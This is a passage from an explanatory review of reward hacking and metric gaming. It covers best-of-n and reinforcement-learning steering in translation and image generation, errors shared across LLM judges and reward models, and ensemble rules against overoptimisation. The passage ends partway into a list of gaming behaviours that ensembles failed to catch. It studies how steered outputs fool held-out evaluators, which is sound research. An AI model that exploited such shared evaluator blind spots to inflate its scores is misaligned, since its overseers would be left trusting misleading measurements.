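Machine translation allows a more systematic test, because it has many automatic metrics and researchers know roughly how they are related. Lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics are networks trained to predict human ratings. They include MetricX, BLEURT and the COMET family (which includes XCOMET and CometKiwi).

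Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 translations of each sentence. They selected one translation with each metric and scored it with all the other metrics. For metrics that need no reference translation, they picked the candidate with the best score, which is ordinary best-of-128. Other metrics compare a translation with a reference, which a translation system does not have when it is in use. For those, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each candidate with the other candidates instead and selects the one with the best average score.

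The baseline was greedy decoding, which builds a single translation by taking the most probable next piece of text at every step. The scores below are averages over 14 language pairs. Higher is better for every metric except MetricX.

| Selected with | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
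| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 | 19.9 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Selecting with XCOMET-XXL raised its own score by 7.6 points. Selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL, from the same family, raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 4.3 points, compared with 3.2 for MetricX, a neural metric from another family, and only 0.3 for chrF. Selecting with any of the four neural metrics lowered both chrF and BLEU, in some cases by a lot. Metrics from the same family do not always rise together, though, since selecting with XCOMET-XXL slightly lowered COMET22.

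Selecting translations with MetricX clearly improved their scores on XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi but made their BLEU scores collapse, so the result of a held-out check depended on which metric was used. The fall in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Only people who read the translations could judge which metrics were right.

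### What human raters made of the translations

Kovacs and colleagues therefore ran a human evaluation on six language pairs, with 400 passages for each. Raters marked the errors in each translation, and the errors added up to a penalty between 0 and 25. The same rater judged every translation of a given passage, so differences in raters' strictness would not distort the comparison.

Raters generally found translations selected with a single metric no better than greedy decoding. They found the selected translations significantly worse in four cases: MetricX from Chinese to English, MetricX-QE (a version that needs no reference) and IndicCOMET from English to Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE from English to Swahili. Other neural metrics had scored these translations as significantly better than greedy decoding. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to fully explain the missing gains, since the same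 raters found a significant improvement over greedy decoding in translations selected with a combination of metrics.

One sentence from a Chinese story shows how both scores can rise on a mistranslation. A buyer phones to ask whether an order has gone out, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can be sent that afternoon. Selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent translation in which the seller does not yet have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 error points for inaccuracy. Its MetricX score was still better than the greedy translation's (0.259 against 0.659, where lower is better), and its XCOMET-XXL score was also slightly higher, so checking either metric against the other would have missed the error. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored the mistranslation below the greedy version.

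Mistakes of this kind may be part of a pattern in which selection made translations more fluent but less accurate. For Chinese user reviews translated with MetricX selection, the average penalty for poor fluency fell from 0.51 to 0.22, while the penalty for inaccuracy rose from 1.23 to 2.36. The pattern did not hold for user reviews translated from English to German, where MetricX selection reduced the penalty for inaccuracy from 2.32 to 0.89, though penalties for style, terminology and similar faults rose.

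Earlier human evaluations had found that selecting translations with a single neural metric did improve them. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems made many fluency errors, which the metrics helped to remove, whereas newer systems are already fluent and have less to gain. In their study, greedy translations got better ratings than the professional reference translations for all six language pairs. The explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the formula, in which the real share of a held-out gain shrinks as the outputs become more alike in quality. It also means that evidence for a held-out metric can go out of date, because even if the metric correctly detected improvements in one generation of systems, its gains may reflect little more than shared error in the next.

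The evaluation is limited because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one language model. It also compared the selected translations with greedy decoding rather than with an average candidate. If random sampling tends to produce slightly worse translations than greedy decoding, the selected translation could be better than most of the 128 candidates and still no better than the greedy one. The ratings therefore show that the metrics overstated the advantage over greedy decoding, but not that the selected translations were worse than an average candidate.

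The neural metrics were still of some use. On the translations that people rated, most of which came from selection, the metrics' scores had positive rank correlations with the human ratings. These correlations ranged from about 0.03 to 0.34 depending on the metric and language pair, and at the low end the scores contain very little information about which translation is better.

### How selection distorts scores for individual translations

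Averages can hide what happens to individual translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern characteristic of false improvement by comparing it with a more trustworthy kind. They improved on the scores of Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, in two ways. They replaced it with the 70-billion-parameter version, which does not involve choosing translations with a metric, and separately used COMET to select from 20 of the smaller model's candidates. They then compared the changes in COMET and chrF for each English-to-Chinese translation.

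After the switch to the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. After selection with COMET, they agreed for about 63%, but for roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Pombal and colleagues note that a rise of that size would ordinarily mean that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

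Selecting translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores in a similar but weaker way, although COMET played no part in the selection. The two metrics' scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. A held-out metric can thus be less biased than the proxy and still be biased in the same direction. For English to Chinese, the average COMET score fell slightly under BLEURT selection (from 87.22 to 87.06), so the average alone would have concealed the distortion. For the other three language pairs in the study, both metrics' averages rose.

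At the 2024 translation competition WMT24, Tower-v2 with COMET selection came first on all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking. Human raters did not confirm that ranking, even though it was based on MetricX and CometKiwi, which had not been used for the selection. Pombal and colleagues also tested how well individual metrics reproduced the human ranking of this entry against its competitors, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, so switching from COMET to a different neural metric brought no benefit in this case.

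Language models used as judges had the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to select Chinese-to-English translations. Higher scores are better in every column below, even where the scores are negative.

| Selected with | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
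| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting with either language-model judge greatly raised that judge's own score and slightly raised the other's, while the conventional metrics, COMET and chrF, fell. A researcher who steered with one judge and checked with the other would have seen both scores rise. The small gain on the held-out judge might still have made a careful reader suspicious. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised InstructScore by 0.08, while selecting with InstructScore itself raised it by 1.21. This table contains no human ratings, so it can't show which evaluator was right.

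Pombal and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern when they used a metric to choose training data instead of individual translations. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on a random 80,000. For English to Chinese, choosing the examples with CometKiwi improved all nine metrics, including BLEU (from 21.7 to 26.2) and chrF (from 24.4 to 26.6). An error shared only by neural metrics probably would not raise a count of matching words. The improvement is likely real because it appeared across so many metrics, but the scores were still biased towards whichever metric had chosen the data, which made it difficult to tell which filter was best.

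### Why evaluators overrate the same outputs

An evaluator learns any patterns that help it predict the labels in its training data, even if they would mean nothing to a person. For example, if most of one actor's photographs in a dataset came from the same website and carry the same faint traces of image compression, two classifiers trained on the dataset may both learn to use those traces to identify the actor. This does little harm on natural photographs, because the traces and the actor's face nearly always appear together. But if adding the traces to an image raises the proxy's score, steering can produce images that contain the traces without the face, and the second classifier will match those images with the actor too.

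Smith and colleagues describe such patterns as predictive but semantically meaningless. Patterns that people understand can cause the same problem. In a set of rated translations, the fluent ones are often also accurate, so a metric can predict the ratings fairly well by scoring fluency. Two metrics trained on similar ratings may both learn this shortcut, and both will then overrate a fluent mistranslation.

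If this explanation is right, high scores should carry over most easily between evaluators with similar data and tasks. The translation results fit this pattern, since gains spread among neural metrics but mostly disappeared or reversed on lexical ones. Choosing an evaluator with a different network design may give limited protection if the data and task stay the same. In the face experiments, MaxViT wrongly matched 74% of the generated images even though its design is quite different from ResNet18's.

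Ho and colleagues found some further support in the privacy defence TL, which trains only the proxy's later layers on the private photographs and leaves the earlier layers as they were after general pretraining. All of the second classifier's layers were trained on the private photographs, so the two networks should have fewer patterns in common. The second classifier's rate of false matches fell from 83% to 31%. But the defence may also have made it harder to generate images that score highly on the proxy, so having fewer shared patterns may not explain the whole drop.

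Two evaluators can also miss the same fault because neither receives the information that would expose it. When MetricX selects translations by comparing them with one another, it never uses the source sentence. If many of the 128 candidates contain the same fluent mistake, a candidate with that mistake will resemble the others and score well. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the loss of accuracy. It can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source sentence, and raters still found the Malayalam translations it selected significantly worse than greedy ones.

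Good performance on ordinary outputs does not rule out shared weaknesses of either kind. The second classifiers in Ho and colleagues' main experiment wrongly matched fewer than 1% of natural photographs, but a researcher could not have predicted their errors on generated images from that figure. Similarly, a value of $\rho$ estimated from ordinary outputs may be too low for steered ones, because steering can make a rare pattern common. Researchers estimating the correlation should therefore include steered outputs that people have rated.

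## How different are evaluators that were trained separately?

Evaluators trained separately often make many of the same mistakes. In panels of language models acting as judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors has ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and choosing judges from different companies often did little to reduce it. Image reward models also share flaws, although researchers have measured these less systematically.

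### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers had reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabulary as an answer to a prompt. The values reflected in the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens differed systematically between base models. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to words, and found them again in reward models they trained themselves while holding the source and amount of preference data constant. Two reward models with the same base are therefore likely to share its biases, even if different people collected the preferences. Their scores can still differ, however. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial differences among the scores of ten reward models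 trained on the same data and the same frozen base.

Preference datasets with different names can overlap. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, note that ImageReward's developers took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests. HPS's developers started from the same collection and edited the prompts with a language model. Both evaluators are likely to be weak on any kind of request that DiffusionDB lacks.

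Labellers also have their own biases. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face in the set. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was larger when they were asked about taste. In simulated rankings built from these choices, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning two in three comparisons.

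Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time, and measured how each attribute correlated with reward models' scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference-trained models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose labelling instructions put less weight on taste, and was not in the top five for CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so they probably acquired this tendency from the preference labels. Editing a face to be more attractive can also make it younger or smoother, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of attractiveness. Still, a developer who steered with PickScore and checked with HPSv2.1 could see both scores rise because the faces had become more attractive.

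Language models are increasingly trained on text generated by other language models, which is another way they can acquire the same tendencies. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a judge favours models trained on its own text, or on text from a model that is related to it by inheritance or belongs to the same family. Two judges with a common ancestor may therefore favour the same answers.

Finally, judges' errors can coincide because some items are hard for all of them. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their mistakes on any given item are independent. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.19 across all items, because both judges make most of their mistakes on the hard ones. This correlation does little harm to a held-out check, which is weakened by errors that go in the same direction on the same item.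 When the first judge is wrong about a hard item, the second is still right half the time, so it does not tend to confirm the mistake.

### The effective number of evaluators

The effective number of evaluators expresses a panel's error correlation as a number of independent judges. Suppose each of $J$ evaluators has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

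$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,[1 + (J-1)\rho]$$

With $m$ independent evaluators, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a mean error correlation of $\rho = 0.39$ count as about 2.2 independent judges, from $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$. A hundred such judges would count as about 2.5, and adding more could never raise the count above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

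Most held-out checks use only one extra evaluator, and then the correlation itself is more informative than the effective number. In the best-of-100 example from the previous section, an error correlation of 0.39 would give the winner an average held-out score of about 2.47 when its true quality was 1.77. (This is only an illustration, because the panel studies correlate right-or-wrong verdicts, not the sizes of scoring errors.)

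The effective number also doesn't determine how often a whole panel is wrong at once. If three judges are each wrong on half the items, and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses this limitation and adds that disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that every member makes.

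### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models, mostly using existing results on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
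|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face results, each shared trait was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after they controlled for company and architecture. Two strong evaluators from different companies may therefore be less independent than one would expect.

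When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, this agreement inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, because wrong answers that matched the marker's counted as correct. The inflation was greatest for models from the same company or family as the marker.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers attract almost every model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline for 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, it used the other 16 to estimate how difficult each question was and how appealing each wrong answer was. Some pairs still failed together more often than this baseline predicted. This excess correlated (at about 0.5) with how readily one model, acting as judge, wrongly endorsed the other's answers on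 a separate set of questions.

The stricter baseline removes too much for some purposes. If all 18 models make the same mistake, the method treats the question as difficult and finds no excess for any pair. This is reasonable for identifying which models are unusually close, but it misses errors common to all models, which no choice of held-out model can expose.

### Panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 items from MNLI, a dataset in which each item asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones.

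The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51, they all gave the same wrong label. "Contradiction" made up about half of the wrong verdicts on the 51 items, though it was the correct label for only 16.5% of items overall.

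Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between actual and independent accuracy to item difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. This measure counts an item that people find easy but models get wrong as a shared error. That is the right way to count it for a held-out check, because a second model would miss the error too.

The majority label is not always correct when people disagree, which could explain some of the correlation but not most of it. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices. Kohli also reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels. This comparison is biased in favor of people, because the correct label was whatever most of them chose, so errors shared by most people were not counted.

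Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found more independence in a panel of small models. They gave five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) two prompts each and counted each combination of model and prompt as a judge, for ten in total. On 1,133 answer pairs, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

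The random seed made a surprisingly large difference in these experiments. Pairs of judges fine-tuned from the same model and differing only in the seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so they made many separate mistakes. The average across different models was 0.24, which is only moderately lower.

The most capable judges had the strongest correlations. The table compares panels from both studies.

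| Panel | Items | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| The same nine judges (Kohli) | RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Ten judges from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

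GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, the average error correlation was only 0.07. A weaker evaluator can therefore add more independent information than a second strong one. Even so, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the panel that mixed frontier and open-weight judges.

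Wrong reference labels could account for much of the 0.56 correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the correct answer appears to make the same error. Suppose 5% of labels were wrong and the judges made independent mistakes on 3% of pairs. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.59 even though their real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the mean correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the open-weight panel, whose judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so the flipped labels made up a small part of their apparent errors. To settle how much of the frontier judges' correlation is real, someone would have to recheck the pairs that all three got "wrong".

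### How the count depends on what is counted

Adding judges does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on MNLI and two similar tasks. Counting right and wrong verdicts as Kohli did, they found effective numbers of only 1.97 to 2.23.

A right-or-wrong count discards information, however. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, the second and third labels both count as wrong, though the second has three times the human support. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the panel's split of votes with the split among people. They asked how many randomly chosen human labels per item would match the full human distribution as closely as the 32 judges did, and found 2.30, 3.75 and 3.45 for the three tasks.

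They then asked how many random human labels would show as much variety in their errors, and got 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50. Variety was a poor guide to accuracy, since judges can err in many different ways and still have an average that is far from the human distribution. Whether a second evaluator will expose the proxy's mistakes depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, so a high variety score for a whole panel is not much reassurance.

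Panels chosen for accuracy alone were never the best available. Li and colleagues swapped at most two members of panels of five or seven, which raised the variety-based count by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy. The swaps replaced strong models that duplicated one another with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy.

### Flaws that image reward models share

Many image reward models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP or BLIP, a similar network for matching pictures and text. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that these models underrate richly detailed pictures because they compare everything in the picture with everything in the prompt. If $I(v;t)$ is the information that the picture and the text have in common, and $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ are the total information in each, then roughly

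$$\text{score} \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two pictures both show all of it. A plain picture with 5 units in total scores $4/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.89, while a detailed one with 16 units scores $4/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.5. The formula is only a rough analogy for how CLIP works, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

For their test, Ba and colleagues took pairs of pictures from an existing preference dataset and added a third, detailed picture for each prompt. To make the third picture, they had a language model expand the prompt and gave the result to a newer image generator. The table shows how often each evaluator gave the supposedly better picture the higher score.

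| Evaluator | Preferred picture over rejected one | Detailed picture over preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |

The evidence of a special weakness on detailed pictures is fairly strong for CLIP and ImageReward, because both did worse on them than on ordinary comparisons. HPSv2 and PickScore did slightly better on the detailed pictures, so the results don't show that weakness in them, although their improvement might have been larger if the detailed pictures were as superior as the researchers assumed. The researchers ranked the detailed picture first because of how they had made it, but some users may not want objects they never asked for.

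In a steering experiment, Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo using CLIP's score as the proxy reward, and the images' average aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. The aesthetic predictor is a simple model built on top of CLIP, but it doesn't use the prompt. An evaluator that shares the proxy's base model can therefore still detect a fault if it measures something different.

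Abdel Magid and colleagues found shared demographic biases when they audited several reward models using sets of matched images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". CLIP and PickScore showed smaller differences. Some matched images also differed in details such as earrings or facial hair, but the rankings were consistent across three datasets.

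They also steered with the reward models, starting from noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and adjusting it to raise the score. Of the images that initially showed a non-White person, 89% were classified as showing a White person after steering with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Steering with PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

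Part of the racial shift might come from the image generators, which may drift back towards their usual output when an unusual starting noise is changed. That can't easily explain the whole effect, because the people in the images mostly stayed non-White when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score instead. The researchers also used CLIP to classify race, which is a particular concern for the result where CLIP was the reward. Even so, a developer who steered with HPS and checked with ImageReward should not expect the ImageReward score to fall when the people in the pictures become White.

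### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Researchers often measure agreement between two evaluators by correlating their scores over many prompts and answers. This can be misleading, because steering depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. If two evaluators both give high scores to all cooking answers and low scores to all tax law answers, their overall correlation will be high even if they never rank the same answer to a cooking question highest.

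*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores with a dataset's reference scores on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

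The two kinds of agreement combine according to how much of the variation lies between prompts. For GPT-5, 74% of the variance in scores was between prompts and 26% was within them. For the reference scores, the split was 81% and 19%. The overall correlation is therefore

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is about 0.06. Nearly all of the overall 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

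Coarse scoring also made selection less effective. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, its choices achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when choosing by its scores for the same pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised both figures. In a small pilot with 24 prompts and several answers from a single model, as in ordinary best-of-n, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible improvement.

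The same problem affects comparisons between two reward models. Bradley–Terry training uses only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's average score is partly arbitrary. A correlation across all prompts mixes these averages with the differences that matter.

The overall correlation between two reward models' errors can overstate or understate how similarly they would respond to steering. Both models may overrate every answer to certain prompts, which raises the correlation but doesn't affect which answer steering favours. If their average errors on each prompt are unrelated, the correlation could be low even when both overrate the longest answer to every prompt, so that longer answers would raise both scores. Researchers can avoid both problems by subtracting each prompt's average from each model's scores and from the human ratings before calculating the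 errors.

### From ordinary outputs to steered ones

Most of these correlations come from exam questions, benchmark items and answers that nobody had steered towards a high score. Landesberg explicitly excludes repeated optimisation from his study. Steering may raise the correlation between two evaluators' errors by making a rare shared error common, or lower it by exploiting an error that only the proxy makes.

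Suppose 1% of a language model's ordinary answers contain invented links, two reward models both overrate those answers by 3 points, and all their other errors are independent with variance 1. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.08. If steering puts invented links in half of the answers, the correlation rises to about 0.69. But if steering puts them in every answer, the correlation falls to zero, because both reward models overrate every answer by the same 3 points. Someone who measured only the correlation would wrongly conclude that their errors were independent. Researchers therefore need to compare the average scores of steered outputs with human ratings, as well as measure the correlation between the evaluators' errors.

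## Does steering against several evaluators at once prevent gaming?

Steering against several evaluators at once makes gaming harder but does not prevent it, because some outputs score well because of errors that all the evaluators share. Once an evaluator's score is part of the steering objective, that evaluator is also no longer held out. Steering then favours outputs that it overrates, so its score can no longer serve as a check on gaming.

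In the best-of-100 example with independent errors, when one evaluator did the selecting, the winner's true quality and its score on the second evaluator both averaged 1.77. If the developer selects with the average of the two scores, the winner's quality rises to about 2.05, but each evaluator now scores it at about 3.07. The second evaluator's score, which was accurate on average, is now about one point too high. Measuring the improvement would take a third evaluator.

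### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a group of evaluators whose scores developers combine into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models.

The mean lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but one very high score can still pull it up. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so an output can't succeed by exploiting some of the models while another scores it correctly. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean $\bar R$:

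$$\bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

The sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some invented scores from five reward models show how the rules differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
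| Good answer that one model underrates | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Poor answer that every model overrates | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks the poor answer in the second row above the ordinary one, and the two cautious rules correct this. They also reject the good answer in the third row, because they treat an outlying score the same way whether the outlying model is wrong or the other four are. None of the rules helps with the last answer.

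Taking the minimum also requires the models to score on comparable scales, but each model's average score for a prompt is partly arbitrary. A model that adds 3 points to every answer will rarely supply the minimum, whatever it has learned about the answers. The added points don't affect which answer has the highest mean score across the models, since they raise every answer's mean equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the scale problem by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

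Training and storing an ensemble also takes extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating a single reward model's uncertainty instead.

### The disagreement of 2023

Two studies in 2023 reached different conclusions about how much ensembles help. Coste and colleagues used a simulation like the one by Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their ensembles usually had five proxies, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. The proxies in an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, covering 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels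 to imitate disagreement among human raters.

With best-of-n, they went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. When the labels were correct, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single proxy, and none showed overoptimisation. With flipped labels the improvement was as much as 75%, but the gold score eventually fell under the mean. It did not fall under the minimum or the disagreement penalty. (Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than the percentages.)

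Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

With flipped labels, the variance among the five proxies' scores rose by about 2.5 times when the language model learned from their mean, but by only about 20% under the disagreement penalty. Steering towards the mean apparently found answers that some proxies overrated and others did not, which may explain why the cautious rules worked.

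However, the simulation favoured ensembles because it left out the shared errors that come from human labels. It flipped labels at random, which adds noise but does not teach every proxy the same mistake, as the crowdworkers' preference for answers with invented links would. The proxies could still share errors from their common pretrained network.

Eisenstein and colleagues used mostly human preference data and built more varied ensembles. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The seed also determined which sample of the pretraining text each network was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds. Others combined five models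 fine-tuned from one pretrained network, as in the simulation by Coste and colleagues.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points in every task and size. They differed more on steered outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. When one model had selected an output, models from the same pretrained network also scored it higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Shared pretraining therefore matters for held-out checks as well as ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues may have underestimated gaming because they split their preference data in half but built both reward models on networks with the same pretraining data.

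To measure the results, they used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, they steered with best-of-n and counted how often the selected summary scored higher than one from the unsteered model:

| Steered with | Win rate over the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretrained network | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

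Under reinforcement learning, the score from the larger T5 evaluator often fell late in steering when the proxy was a single reward model or an ensemble built from one pretrained network. When the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, the score fell only for the smallest reward models. Scores from PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, fell in more cases than the T5 scores. The T5 evaluator probably failed to detect some of the gaming because it shared training data with the proxies.

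The choice of rule made little difference in these experiments. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on Reddit summaries. Caution helps most when individual models make large errors of their own, so this result is consistent with the simulation, where the proxies were very small and a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

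### Gaming that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for output changes that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five. They measured each one during reinforcement learning that used as its reward the mean score from five reward models with different pretraining seeds.

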